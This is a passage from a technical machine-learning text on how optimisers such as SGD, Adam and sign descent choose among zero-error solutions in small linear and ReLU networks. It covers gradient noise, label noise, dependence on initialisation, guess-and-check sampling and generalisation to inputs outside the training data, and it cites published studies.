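If the noise is equally strong in every direction, each singular value s of M₁ contributes s² + 1/s² to S. This term is smallest at s = 1, so S is lowest when M₁ is orthogonal, meaning that all its singular values are 1 and it rotates or reflects its input without changing any length. For example, the first layer may turn the input by 40 degrees as long as the second turns it back. S has the same value for every orthogonal M₁ paired with its inverse, including the zero-weight solution.

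Arditi and colleagues trained networks with 16 inputs from 16 random seeds, for two million steps, with a step size of 0.02 and 64 examples per step. They averaged the weights over the last one per cent of training to reduce jitter. The layers were nearly orthogonal but generally not close to the identity. The remaining rotation depended on the starting weights.

Weight decay on W₁ and W₂ favours M₁ = M₂ = I, the only orthogonal pair with zero weights. With a decay strength of 0.01, the layers moved close to this solution, but some runs from large random starting weights ended near a reflection instead, with one eigenvalue of −1 and the rest 1. The reflection is the counterpart of a = b = −1, and no continuous path through the solutions connects it to the identity.

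### Unequal noise and the fourth-root law

Now let the noise variance v differ between outputs. In the direction of an output with variance v, the contribution to S is

```
s² + v/s²
```

Setting the derivative 2s − 2v/s³ to zero gives s⁴ = v. The singular values of the first layer should therefore be the fourth roots of the noise variances, and those of the second layer should be the inverses of the first layer's. Where an output is noisy, a smaller second-layer weight passes less noise back to the first layer, and the first-layer weight grows to compensate.

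If two outputs have noise variances of 1.6 and 0.4, the fourth roots of those variances are 1.125 and 0.795, so the first layer stretches one direction by 12.5 per cent and shrinks the other by about 20 per cent. The second layer multiplies them by 0.889 and 1.257, which undoes both changes. The contributions to S add up to 3.79, compared with 4 at the zero-weight solution. The advantage is small, but nothing in the original loss opposes it.

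In five runs with 16 outputs, the singular values closely followed the fourth-root law. Arditi and colleagues also tested nine combinations of step size and batch size, with ten runs each and the largest noise variance set to 100 times the smallest. They compared M₁ᵀM₁, which contains the squared singular values and their directions, with its predicted value. The average error was between 0.5 and 4.8 per cent, while the zero-weight solution would have been off by 58.5 per cent. Agreement was best with small steps and large batches, which reduce the fluctuations around the predicted point.

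Weight decay no longer leads to zero weights in this case. Its penalty is quadratic, so its pull fades as the weights approach zero and is exactly zero when they arrive. The force from S at that point is proportional to 1 − v, which is zero only if v = 1. The weights must settle somewhere in between. With decay strength γ and κ = αd/K, the singular value is the positive solution of

```
(γ + κ)s⁴ − γs³ + γs − (γ + κv) = 0
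```

For the two outputs above, setting γ = κ gives about 1.09 and 0.88. Making the decay ten times stronger brings these to 1.02 and 0.97, closer to 1. The singular values in the experiments closely matched this equation.

### Two factors instead of one matrix

Writing each weight matrix as a product of two trainable matrices changes the outcome. The network can still represent the same functions, but its gradients are different.

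A one-dimensional layer that computes (1 + pq)x shows why. It is the identity whenever p or q is zero. With noise ε in the targets, the derivatives for p and q are then −2εqx and −2εpx, and the expected squared gradient is 4(p² + q²), which is zero only if both p and q are zero. S therefore works exactly like weight decay, even though the loss has no added penalty.

Arditi and colleagues proved that the same holds for the two-layer network with matrix factors, whether or not the noise is equal. They then trained both versions for 800,000 steps, with six runs each, and also replaced the linear blocks with ReLU blocks. The table gives the size of what each residual block adds to its input after training, summed over the two blocks, relative to the size of the network's input.

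| Weights in each block | Activation | Equal noise | Unequal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| one matrix | linear | 0.915 | 1.203 |
| one matrix | ReLU | 0.868 | 0.805 |
| two factors | linear | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| two factors | ReLU | 0.0028 | 0.0030 |

All these networks computed the identity to within one per cent. The single-matrix blocks made large changes that cancelled each other, while the factored blocks did almost nothing. The linear versions started from identical functions that already computed the identity, so neither the starting function nor the set of possible functions explains the difference. The proof covers only linear blocks, so the ReLU result is empirical.

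This collapse is risky because when both factors are zero, both gradients are zero for any target, so SGD can't leave that point. Here, zero weights happen to be a correct solution.

### Deeper networks

With three or more layers, the calculation predicts that only the first and last layers reflect the differences in noise. Every layer between them is an orthogonal matrix times a single number. For noise variances of 1.6 and 0.4, a three-layer network should have these singular values:

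| Layer | Noisier direction | Quieter direction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.135 | 0.802 |
| Middle | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Last | 0.897 | 1.269 |

The best total stretch has the same proportions after one layer as after two, so the middle layer stretches every direction equally. Six runs with three layers and 16 dimensions agreed with the prediction, as did six runs with four layers and six with five, both in 8 dimensions.

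Behind all these results is a balance between neighbouring layers. If one layer is multiplied by c and the next divided by c, the function stays the same, but the expected squared gradient of the first is divided by c² and that of the second multiplied by c². Their sum can be at its minimum only if the two are already equal. Ziyin and colleagues derive this balance for ReLU networks on any task. With a weight decay of strength γ in an ordinary network without skip connections, it becomes

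```
α × (difference in squared gradients) = 4γ × (difference in squared weights)
```

so gradient noise tends to equalise the layers' gradients and weight decay their weights, and in general training can't do both.

### Where the predictions fail

Nobody has proved that SGD converges to the minimum of S in these networks. The derivation corrects for one step at a time and keeps only the leading term in the step size. The evidence that it applies over millions of steps comes from the experiments.

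The prediction fails in at least one kind of experiment. Arditi and colleagues gave both the inputs and the noise unequal variances in two dimensions. The prediction was accurate when the high-variance directions of the inputs and the noise were parallel or perpendicular. At 45 degrees the error was larger, it grew with the inequality of the variances, and it persisted when the step size fell from 0.02 to 0.005. They leave the cause open, but a more exact theory of SGD near its minima, which *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* summarises, suggests one possibility. In that theory, the weights drift in the direction that would reduce the noise-weighted curvature if the noise did not change with the weights. This drift need not follow the downhill direction of any single loss, so the weights may not settle at the minimum of S.

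If one output has no noise but the others have some, S has no minimum among the solutions, because it keeps falling as the first layer shrinks towards zero in that output's direction and the second grows without limit. If the noise in that output has a variance of 0.0001 instead, S does have a minimum, where the first layer multiplies that direction by 0.1 and the second multiplies it by 10.

The experiments also used a fresh random sample at every step, a constant step size and plain SGD. They do not cover momentum, Adam or a fixed set of training examples.

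### Why the three-neuron network shows no such drift

The three-neuron task has exact targets, so neither item has a gradient at zero error. S is therefore zero for every member of the solution family, and nothing moves the weights along it. A two-layer version of the network would also stop, because its imbalance a² − b² shrinks only while there are errors.

Adding noise to the targets would not change which solution the single-layer network reaches either. The gradient on one item would be a multiple of εxᵀ, which doesn't depend on W, so S would be constant along the family. The weights would jitter in the data plane for ever, but Wn would keep its starting value.

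Ziyin and colleagues conclude that results based on conserved quantities hold for SGD only when the steps are infinitely small. The delta rule is an exception, because it conserves Wn at any step size. Their theorem excludes such a quantity only because it also allows for weight decay, which shrinks Wn.

With a hidden layer of three neurons and noisy targets, S would vary but would not favour the identity function. The two training items use only two directions of the hidden layer. Any second-layer weights on the third direction pass noise back to the first layer without helping to reproduce the items, so S is lowest when those weights are zero. The whole network then has rank two and cannot compute the identity, which has rank three. In the experiments of Arditi and colleagues, the data already determine the function, so gradient noise selects among ways of computing the identity.

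### Earlier work on label noise

The idea is several years older than the identity study. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, examined SGD when fresh noise is added to the target at each step. For a model h(x, θ) with a single output, they proved that a point with zero error on the clean targets attracts the weights exactly when it is a local minimum, among such points, of

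```
(1/n) × Σᵢ ‖∇h(xᵢ, θ)‖²
```

where ∇h is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The gradient of the loss is this vector times the noise, so for equal noise the expression is S again, up to a constant factor. Their picture of training also has two phases, a fast descent to zero error and a much slower movement among the solutions.

Blanc and colleagues tested whether SGD could recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 random measurements, starting at the identity matrix. SGD fitted the measurements quickly with or without label noise, but the error on new measurements eventually fell to zero only when label noise was added, and otherwise stayed high. They also fitted 12 points with two-layer ReLU networks. Each random start gave a different curve, often with needless bends, until they added label noise, which made the curves simple and nearly the same. They report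 that label noise has no such effect, in theory or in practice, on ReLU networks with only one layer of trainable weights. The three-neuron network is a linear example of the same limitation.

For squared error, their expression is also proportional to a common measure of sharpness, the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the weights. Their theorem therefore became part of the evidence that SGD tends to find flat minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) showed that this relation fails when there are several outputs with unequal noise. In deep linear networks, minimising S gives the flattest solution only if the noise is equal in all directions. For a two-layer identity task with two outputs and noise variances in the ratio 100 to 1, the paper's formula gives a trace 2.3 times the lowest possible. In an experiment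 with unequal noise, the sharpness stopped rising when Xu and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, as expected if minibatch noise was causing the rise.

### Adam and a different kind of sharpness

Near a solution with label noise, Adam's divisor for each weight is proportional to the square root of the loss's curvature along that weight, written Hᵢᵢ. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* derives the consequence for very small steps:

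```
SGD reduces    Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ
Adam reduces   Σᵢ √Hᵢᵢ
```

The square root favours solutions in which a few weights have high curvature and many have none. One test involved finding 50 nonzero coefficients among 10,000, with each coefficient expressed as a difference of two squares. Adam's error on new data dropped abruptly at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as examples were added. But when the task was to recover a low-rank matrix, SGD did better than Adam in linear networks of two and five layers.

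For the identity task with equal noise, the two measures have the same minimum. Adam's measure is the sum, over all hidden neurons, of the length of the neuron's row in M₁ and the length of its column in M₂. Since M₁M₂ = I, the dot product of the row and the column is 1, so their lengths add up to at least 2. They add up to exactly 2 only if the row and the column are the same vector of length 1, and when this holds for every neuron, both matrices are orthogonal. Adam should therefore also end at orthogonal layers, but no run has tested this yet. The calculation doesn't extend to unequal noise, because Adam's formula assumes that the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian.

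The theory also requires β₂ to approach 1 as the step size shrinks, and it leaves out weight decay. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, keep β₁ and β₂ fixed and study a shorter stretch of training, with the number of steps proportional to 1/α instead of 1/α². They find that a higher β₂ pushes Adam more strongly towards sharper regions when batches are large, but that minibatch noise can reverse this effect when they are small. Their experiments with language models support both predictions qualitatively. Batch size and how long training continues after the error stops falling can therefore affect whether Adam moves towards flatter or sharper solutions.

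## Does training forget its start and its optimiser?

In the three-neuron network, the solution depends on the exact starting weights and the update rule. According to an opposing view, these details matter little in larger networks. If we draw a network's weights at random, some functions come up far more often than others, because far more weight settings produce them. If the imbalance is large enough, any reasonable optimiser will usually end at one of the common functions. The solution then depends mainly on the architecture.

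### Random networks that fit the data

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this view by comparing two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S:

```
P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)    draw random weights, keep only networks that fit S
P_OPT(f|S)                draw random weights, then train until the network fits S
```

Here P(f) is the chance that random weights produce f, and P(S) is the chance that they fit the training set.

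Their main experiment trained a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd digits from even ones in 10,000 MNIST images. They defined a network's function by its labels for 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. They trained the network a million times with SGD and also drew a million samples of random networks that fit the data. For these samples they used a Gaussian process, which approximates very wide networks, because finding finite random networks that fit 10,000 images is infeasible.

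The SGD runs and the random networks had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random networks. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the random networks. For the most common functions, the probabilities in the two samples typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The match was also good for Adam and three related optimisers.

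A factor of ten is small when probabilities range over many powers of ten, but it still allows real differences between optimisers. With Adam, the average test error rose from 1.13 per cent with 32 images per step to 2.67 per cent with 512. Mingard and colleagues treat such differences as second-order effects.

The match also depends on a large imbalance between functions. With 20 per cent of the training labels randomised, the functions found by both methods made up 99.3 per cent of the random networks but only 24.3 per cent of the trained ones. The trained networks' average error was 13.4 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for the random networks.

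### The three-neuron network with random weights

For the three-neuron network, we can calculate both distributions exactly. We draw all nine weights independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance s², and keep only the matrices that reproduce both training items.

Whether W reproduces the items depends only on how it acts on the data plane. For independent Gaussian weights of equal variance, this is statistically independent of Wn, the action on the unseen direction. Selecting the matrices that fit therefore doesn't change the distribution of Wn, and the remaining matrices have the form

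```
W = P + G(I − P)
```

where G is a fresh matrix of Gaussian weights. (Exact zero error has probability zero, so strictly we accept any error below a small tolerance and let the tolerance shrink. The independence holds at every tolerance.)

This is the SGD endpoint formula with G in place of W₀, so gradient descent from Gaussian weights gives exactly the same distribution of solutions as random sampling of Gaussian weights. In this network, SGD therefore samples from the random networks that fit the data, and it does so because it leaves Wn at its initial value.

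Both methods assign zero probability to the identity. The probability density at the identity is e^(−1/(2s²)) times the density at P, which is 0.61 times for s = 1 and about 10⁻⁸⁷ times for s = 0.05. Mingard and colleagues avoid zero probabilities by treating all networks that give the same labels on a finite test set as one function.

Adam doesn't match this distribution. With s = 0.05, the sampled values of u₁ average −0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Sign descent from the same random starts averages about −0.49, more than five standard deviations away.

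The match with SGD also depends on drawing the weights from a Gaussian. If the weights are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the matrices that fit have u₁ uniform between −1 and 0, and u₂ and u₃ uniform between 0 and 1. Their average is (−½, ½, ½), whereas gradient descent from the same uniform starts gives an average of (−⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Sign descent started from zeros also ends at (−½, ½, ½). It agrees with uniform sampling because uniform sampling limits every weight to the same range and sign descent minimises the largest weight, and both use the largest-entry norm. The choice of random distribution therefore determines which optimiser resembles random sampling, even in a network with nine weights.

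### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran a more direct test on larger networks. They drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly, a method they call guess and check. With small training sets, its test accuracy was comparable to SGD's. The idea behind this result, the volume hypothesis, is that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that work well on new data take up much more volume than those that don't.

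Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the match between SGD and guess and check to poor starting weights for SGD. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to separate the digits 0 and 7, using 16 images. With starting weights uniform between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD reached 83.6 per cent accuracy and guess and check 82.8 per cent. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny once all the labels are right, and SGD practically stops. With the usual smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guess and check's accuracy didn't change, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these ReLU networks by a positive number doesn't change the predicted labels.

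Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute that benefit to SGD. Making the networks deeper generally hurt guess and check and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

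Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved a result close to the three-neuron calculation. Their task is to recover an unknown matrix from measurements, which are weighted sums of its entries, using a product of several weight matrices. The two training items in the three-neuron task likewise give six weighted sums of nine weights. When the hidden layers are very wide, the entries of a random product behave like independent Gaussians. Guess and check, which keeps only the random products that fit the data, then leaves the unmeasured directions as random as before, so it does no better in those directions than a single random draw. In this case, gradient descent from small weights can recover a low-rank matrix if the measurements are suitable.

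Depth has the opposite effect to width. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so guess and check succeeds in deep linear networks if the unknown matrix has rank one. In experiments with 5-by-5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, as predicted. The preference for rank one would not help find the identity, which has full rank.

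The amount of data may explain why earlier tests disagreed. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, because guess and check soon becomes too slow. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a more efficient method to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method is a random walk that favours combinations it has rarely visited. They tested networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1, with 30, 300 and 600 training images, and found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Mingard and colleagues similarly found that SGD and random sampling matched more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

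There is theoretical support too. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, studied ReLU networks drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data with weights in a fixed range. If a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the chance that a random network of width W and depth D is noticeably wrong on a new input is at most about

```
w d W D / n
```

for n training examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is because a small network can be built into a large one in a huge number of ways, so its function takes up a large volume.

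A small ReLU network can compute the identity, so the theorem covers autoassociation. However, the theorem assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. If the training inputs all lie in a plane, as in the three-neuron task, the theorem guarantees nothing about inputs outside that plane.

### ResNets started at 25 different scales

Guess and check removes the optimiser. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) kept the optimiser and varied the size of the starting weights. They trained ResNet-9, a small convolutional network with skip connections, to classify photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activity to a standard mean and variance within every batch.

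They multiplied the random starting weights by 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5. For each scale they ran SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay) and Muon, with five batch sizes and ten random seeds. All 6,250 runs used an initial learning rate of 0.001 and 300 passes through the data. For each run they measured the test accuracy of the network with the lowest validation loss. They then averaged over seeds and defined initialisation memory as the difference in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales.

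With SGD and 128 images per step, training accuracy was above 99.5 per cent at every scale, but test accuracy fell from about 85 per cent at the smallest scale to under 59 per cent at the largest. The spread in test accuracy was 26.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. With 16 images per step, the spread was 22.8 points for SGD, 10.9 for SGD with momentum and 1.6 for Adam.

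With low-rate SGD, the spread was still about 26 points after 5,000 passes, so more training time was not enough to remove it. SGD did forget the scale under other settings. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.01, the spread was 0.3 points at both batch sizes. A standard well-tuned recipe (learning rate 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered training images) had no measurable spread at 128 images per step and reached 94.2 per cent test accuracy, the highest in the study. Forgetting therefore depends on the whole training recipe, not just the choice of optimiser.

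Deeper networks had slightly smaller spreads with SGD, 24.2 points for 56 layers and 20.4 for 110. The smaller spreads don't indicate better forgetting, because at large scales these networks increasingly failed to fit even the training images.

Batch normalisation probably explains much of the contrast between SGD and Adam. Multiplying the weights of a normalised layer by c leaves its output unchanged and divides its gradient by c. Relative to the weights, an SGD step is then c² times smaller, but an Adam step is only c times smaller because Adam cancels the size of the gradient. Large starting weights therefore act much like a very low learning rate. Between the smallest and largest scales, the relative step differs by a factor of 625 for SGD and 25 for Adam.

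The same property is a problem for the view that optimisers mostly sample from the random networks that fit the data. The scale of the starting weights has almost no effect on which labels a random normalised network gives, so it should also have almost no effect on the labels given by those that fit the data. But the accuracy of SGD with a low learning rate varied by 26.5 points across these scales, so at most of them it can't have been sampling from the distribution of such networks.

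### How long forgetting takes

Das and colleagues argue that the number of passes is the wrong measure of time. They propose three quantities that add up over the steps of training, written here with α for the learning rate, K for the batch size and λ for the strength of weight decay:

```
SGD noise:          (1/K) Σ α²
weight decay:       λ Σ α
adaptive methods:   Σ α
```

The derivation uses the imbalance a² − b² in a two-weight model, like the one-number-per-layer network in the gradient-noise section. SGD changes the imbalance only in proportion to α² per step, and the part due to batch noise is divided by K. Weight decay shrinks the imbalance at a rate proportional to αλ. Adaptive methods such as Adam change it in proportion to α, because they rescale the two gradients separately, so the first-order changes in a² and b² no longer cancel.

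The first quantity can be checked against their SGD runs without weight decay. The table assumes about 40,000 training images, as their figures imply, and 300 passes unless stated otherwise. Like their estimates, it ignores that the learning rate is gradually lowered.

| Batch size | Learning rate | (1/K) Σ α² | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001, 5,000 passes | 0.012 | about 26 |
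| 16 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 470 | 4.5 |

The order is nearly perfect, which explains why 5,000 passes at a low learning rate have less effect than 300 passes at a higher one. But the spread is still above zero at 470, so its decline can't be simple exponential decay.

An exponential model of forgetting fits weight decay better. If decay acted alone, the fraction of a starting weight left after training would be e^(−λΣα). At a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a decay of 0.001 gives λΣα = 0.94, which would leave 39 per cent of the starting weight. The spread was still 17.4 points. A decay of 0.005 gives 4.7, which would leave about 1 per cent, and the spread fell below 1 point. The three-neuron network follows the same rule in the unseen direction, where half of W₀n remained when λΣα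 was 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

An optimiser can change the imbalance without erasing it. Suppose the weights a and b start at 2 and 0.1, and their product has to reach 1. Sign descent raises both by the same amount and stops at about 2.33 and 0.43. The imbalance grows from 3.99 to 5.24, but the difference a − b keeps its starting value of 1.9, so the final weights still depend on the start. Σα therefore measures how far an adaptive method can move the weights, but whether that movement erases the start depends on the network and the data.

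Das and colleagues describe the three quantities as organising principles rather than theorems for networks like theirs. They tested only normalised ResNets on one dataset and varied only the overall scale of the starting weights.

### Why Adam's endpoint can still depend on its start

With Adam, the starting scale had little lasting effect on the ResNets' test accuracy, but the three-neuron network reached different matrices from zeros and from ones. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Das and colleagues measured test accuracy averaged over seeds. Two networks that make equally many mistakes have the same accuracy, even if their weights or the functions they compute differ. Krause and Reimann compared individual weights in a single layer without normalisation.

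If we applied the ResNet measure to the three-neuron task with test inputs from the data plane, the spread would be zero for every optimiser, because every solution reproduces these inputs perfectly. Even the delta rule would count as forgetting its start, although it leaves Wn unchanged. With inputs outside the plane, the delta rule's error would depend on the starting scale s, since the expected squared distance from the identity is 1 + 3s². A small initialisation memory therefore means that accuracy no longer depends on the starting scale, though the weights and the function may still depend on it.

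### Equal accuracy, different solutions

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and accuracy on a single task, and should also ask what kind of solution each one produces.

One of their examples concerns catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST, one after another, each with its pixels shuffled differently. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately, and used the test error on each version to decide when to stop training on it. The networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy over all three versions, because they had forgotten less of the earlier ones. Their hidden activity also occupied fewer dimensions, even when all three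 optimisers started from the same weights.

Pascanu and colleagues suggest this happens because SGD and AdamW treat each weight separately, so several weights may correct the same error and overshoot together. Shampoo partly accounts for how weights interact, so it should disturb less of the hidden layer. The lower dimension fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, and they present their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. Still, the experiment shows a difference between the optimisers that measuring accuracy on one task would not have shown.

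*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) found another such difference between SGD and a quasi-Newton method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose its steps. Paths between SGD solutions tended to cross lower loss barriers than paths between quasi-Newton solutions, even when early stopping kept both kinds of solution accurate on test data.

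The most direct comparison of functions comes from Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026). In *Same Error, Different Function*, they trained networks to predict how much the prices of large US shares would fluctuate the next day. They paired each of four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the twelve combinations separately and trained each 13 times. The errors on 564,795 test observations were nearly equal, and the average errors differed significantly in only 7 of the 66 pairs of combinations.

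Cortesi and colleagues then gave the optimisers the same three sets of starting weights and the same order of data. In eleven of twelve comparisons between two optimisers on the same architecture, the predictions differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as those from repeated runs of either optimiser. The exception was the transformer trained with Adam and Muon. Two optimisers' predictions differed by 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, but the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7 per cent of it. The networks also relied on different parts of the price history. When the forecasts were used to choose shares, the amount of trading varied by up to 58 per cent between portfolios with similar returns for their risk.

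These networks did not fit their training data exactly, and a simple linear model had a slightly lower test error than any of them. The differences are therefore between nearly equal solutions to a noisy task, not between solutions with zero error. Learning rate and weight decay were tuned separately for each optimiser, so they may account for part of the effect.

The random seed mattered as well. In the transformers, predictions from two Adam runs with different seeds were typically 0.046 apart on a standardised scale, and those from two Muon runs were 0.051 apart. Predictions from an Adam run and a Muon run were only slightly further apart, at 0.055. These distances show that runs don't all end at the same function, but they don't isolate the effect of the starting weights, because the seed also sets the order of the data.

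## Does the choice of solution matter for inputs never trained on?

Every solution of the three-neuron task turns an input x into x + u(m·x), where m·x = x₁ − x₂ − x₃. Because m·x is zero for both training items, every solution reproduces any weighted sum of them. For example, every solution reproduces (1,−1,2), which is twice (1,0,1) minus (1,1,0), although −1 and 2 lie outside the range of the training data. On inputs that are not weighted sums of the training items, solutions with different u give different outputs.

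For the input (1,0,0), m·x is 1, so the output is x + u, which is the first column of W. The table shows this output for the identity and for the SGD and Adam matrices from the all-zero and all-one starts. The table's last column shows where the output settles if we keep feeding it back as the next input.

| Solution | Output for (1,0,0) | After many passes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
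| SGD, all zeros | (0.667, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.667, 0.333, 0.333) |
| Adam, all zeros | (0.550, 0.500, 0.500) | (0.689, 0.345, 0.345) |
| SGD, all ones | (0.333, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Adam, all ones | (0.450, 0.052, 0.049) | (0.155, 0.080, 0.075) |

The size of the error on any input is the length of u times the absolute value of m·x. The solutions therefore rank the same way on every new input outside the data plane. Adam started from ones gives the smallest error, and Adam started from zeros gives the largest. The error also grows with distance from the plane. For (0,1,1), m·x is −2, so each solution's error is twice as large as for (1,0,0).

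Whether the identity gives the best answer depends on the network's purpose. If the rule x₁ = x₂ + x₃ holds only because there were just two examples, the network should return (1,0,0) unchanged. If the rule is real and (1,0,0) is a damaged pattern, SGD from zeros gives the best repair, because its output is the nearest point that fits the rule. The other three trained networks also reach points that fit the rule after repeated passes, but they reach different ones.

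### Span or symmetry?

Krause and Reimann tested generalisation with their other training set, (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). They trained a linear network, a network with tanh outputs and a network with sigmoid outputs, and measured the mean squared error on all eight binary patterns.

| Pattern | Sigmoid | Tanh | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,0), trained | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |
| (0,0,1), trained | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |
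| (0,0,0) | 0.2500 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| (0,1,1) | 0.1663 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| (1,0,0) | 0.3330 | 0.3716 | 0.4251 |
| (1,0,1) | 0.3100 | 0.2459 | 0.4251 |
| (1,1,0) | 0.3099 | 0.3008 | 0.4251 |
| (1,1,1) | 0.4043 | 0.1751 | 0.4251 |

All three networks fail on the four patterns that begin with 1. On this training set, the weights from input 1 keep their starting values. In the linear network, these weights add the same error to all four patterns, so the same number appears four times. Starting weights of zero would have given 0.333 and starting weights of one would have given 0.667, so this network must have started from random weights.

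We can work out what those weights were. A first column of (0.283, 0.499, 0.716) reproduces the printed linear error and all four printed tanh errors to within 0.0003. The two networks therefore almost certainly had the same starting weights from input 1, and those weights account for all their failures.

Krause and Reimann explain the linear network's successes by symmetry. The symmetry group of a training set consists of all rearrangements of the neurons that leave the set unchanged. Here there are only two, which are swapping neurons 2 and 3 and leaving every neuron in place. Krause and Reimann state that a linear network also reproduces any pattern that can be added to the training set without changing this group.

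Their table contradicts this. Swapping neurons 2 and 3 leaves the pattern (1,1,1) unchanged, so adding it preserves the symmetry, but the linear network gets it wrong. Symmetry isn't necessary for a correct output either. Adding (0,2,−1) would break the symmetry, because the swap turns it into (0,−1,2), but the linear network reproduces it exactly.

The span of the training items decides the matter, as Krause and Reimann also show in the same passage. The patterns (0,0,0) and (0,1,1) are weighted sums of the training items, and the four failures are not. (Whether the weights themselves reflect the symmetry is a separate question, for the next section.)

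### What the nonlinear networks learned

Krause and Reimann conclude from these results that nonlinear networks tend to learn individual items, while linear ones learn relations. The sigmoid network fails on two patterns that the linear network gets right, but each failure has a more specific cause.

The network has no bias (an adjustable constant added to a neuron's net input). For the input (0,0,0), every net input is therefore 0, and the sigmoid outputs 0.5. The error is 0.25 whatever the weights are, so no training procedure could have avoided it.

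The failure on (0,1,1) depends on the solution. A training error of 0.0003 corresponds to net inputs of about 4 where the target is 1 and −4 where it is 0. For (0,1,1), the second output receives 4 from its own input and −4 from the third input, which cancel to give an output of 0.5. The third output is also 0.5 for the same reason, so the error should be about 0.167, close to the 0.166 in the table.

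Other weights would avoid the cancellation. If each neuron's connection to itself were 8 instead of 4, the network would fit the training items slightly better, and its output for (0,1,1) would be about (0, 0.98, 0.98). The network would almost exactly reproduce all four patterns that begin with 0 if each output had a bias of −4 and inputs 2 and 3 had weights of 8 to their own outputs and weights of 0 to the other outputs.

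The identity matrix does not solve the nonlinear tasks. With W = I, the sigmoid network turns (0,1,0) into (0.5, 0.73, 0.5), and the tanh network turns it into (0, 0.76, 0). To get close to 1, the tanh network needs larger weights, about 2.43 in Krause and Reimann's analysis. With these weights, it matches the linear network on binary patterns but not on the values between them. It turns (0, 0.5, 0) into about (0, 0.84, 0), while the linear network returns the input unchanged.

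The two nonlinear networks differ more when their outputs are repeatedly fed back in as inputs. In the sigmoid network, every tested input ended at one of the two training items, so the network works as an associative memory and can fairly be described as "learning items". That description doesn't fit the tanh network, where every tested input ended at (0,1,1), which was not a training item.

### Copying even numbers

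Weights from an inactive input are also central to a much older dispute over whether neural networks can learn "the same as" from examples. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) trained networks with ten inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs to copy binary numbers. Networks trained on all 1,024 ten-digit numbers mastered the task, but those trained only on even numbers, which end in 0, failed on odd ones, typically changing the final 1 to 0. Varying the learning rate, the number of hidden neurons or layers, and the order of the examples did not help. Adults whom Marcus asked informally expected the output for a row of ones to be a row of ones.

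The failure follows from backpropagation, which extends the delta rule to networks with hidden layers. As under the delta rule, the weights from an input that is always 0 never change. The weights into the last output change only in response to that output's own errors, so training the other outputs to copy their inputs does not train these weights to copy. The last output's target is always 0, so it learns to stay at 0.

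A single linear layer started at zeros would learn the projection solution, which copies nine digits and deletes the tenth. Adam would reach the same matrix, because the unseen direction lies along an axis.

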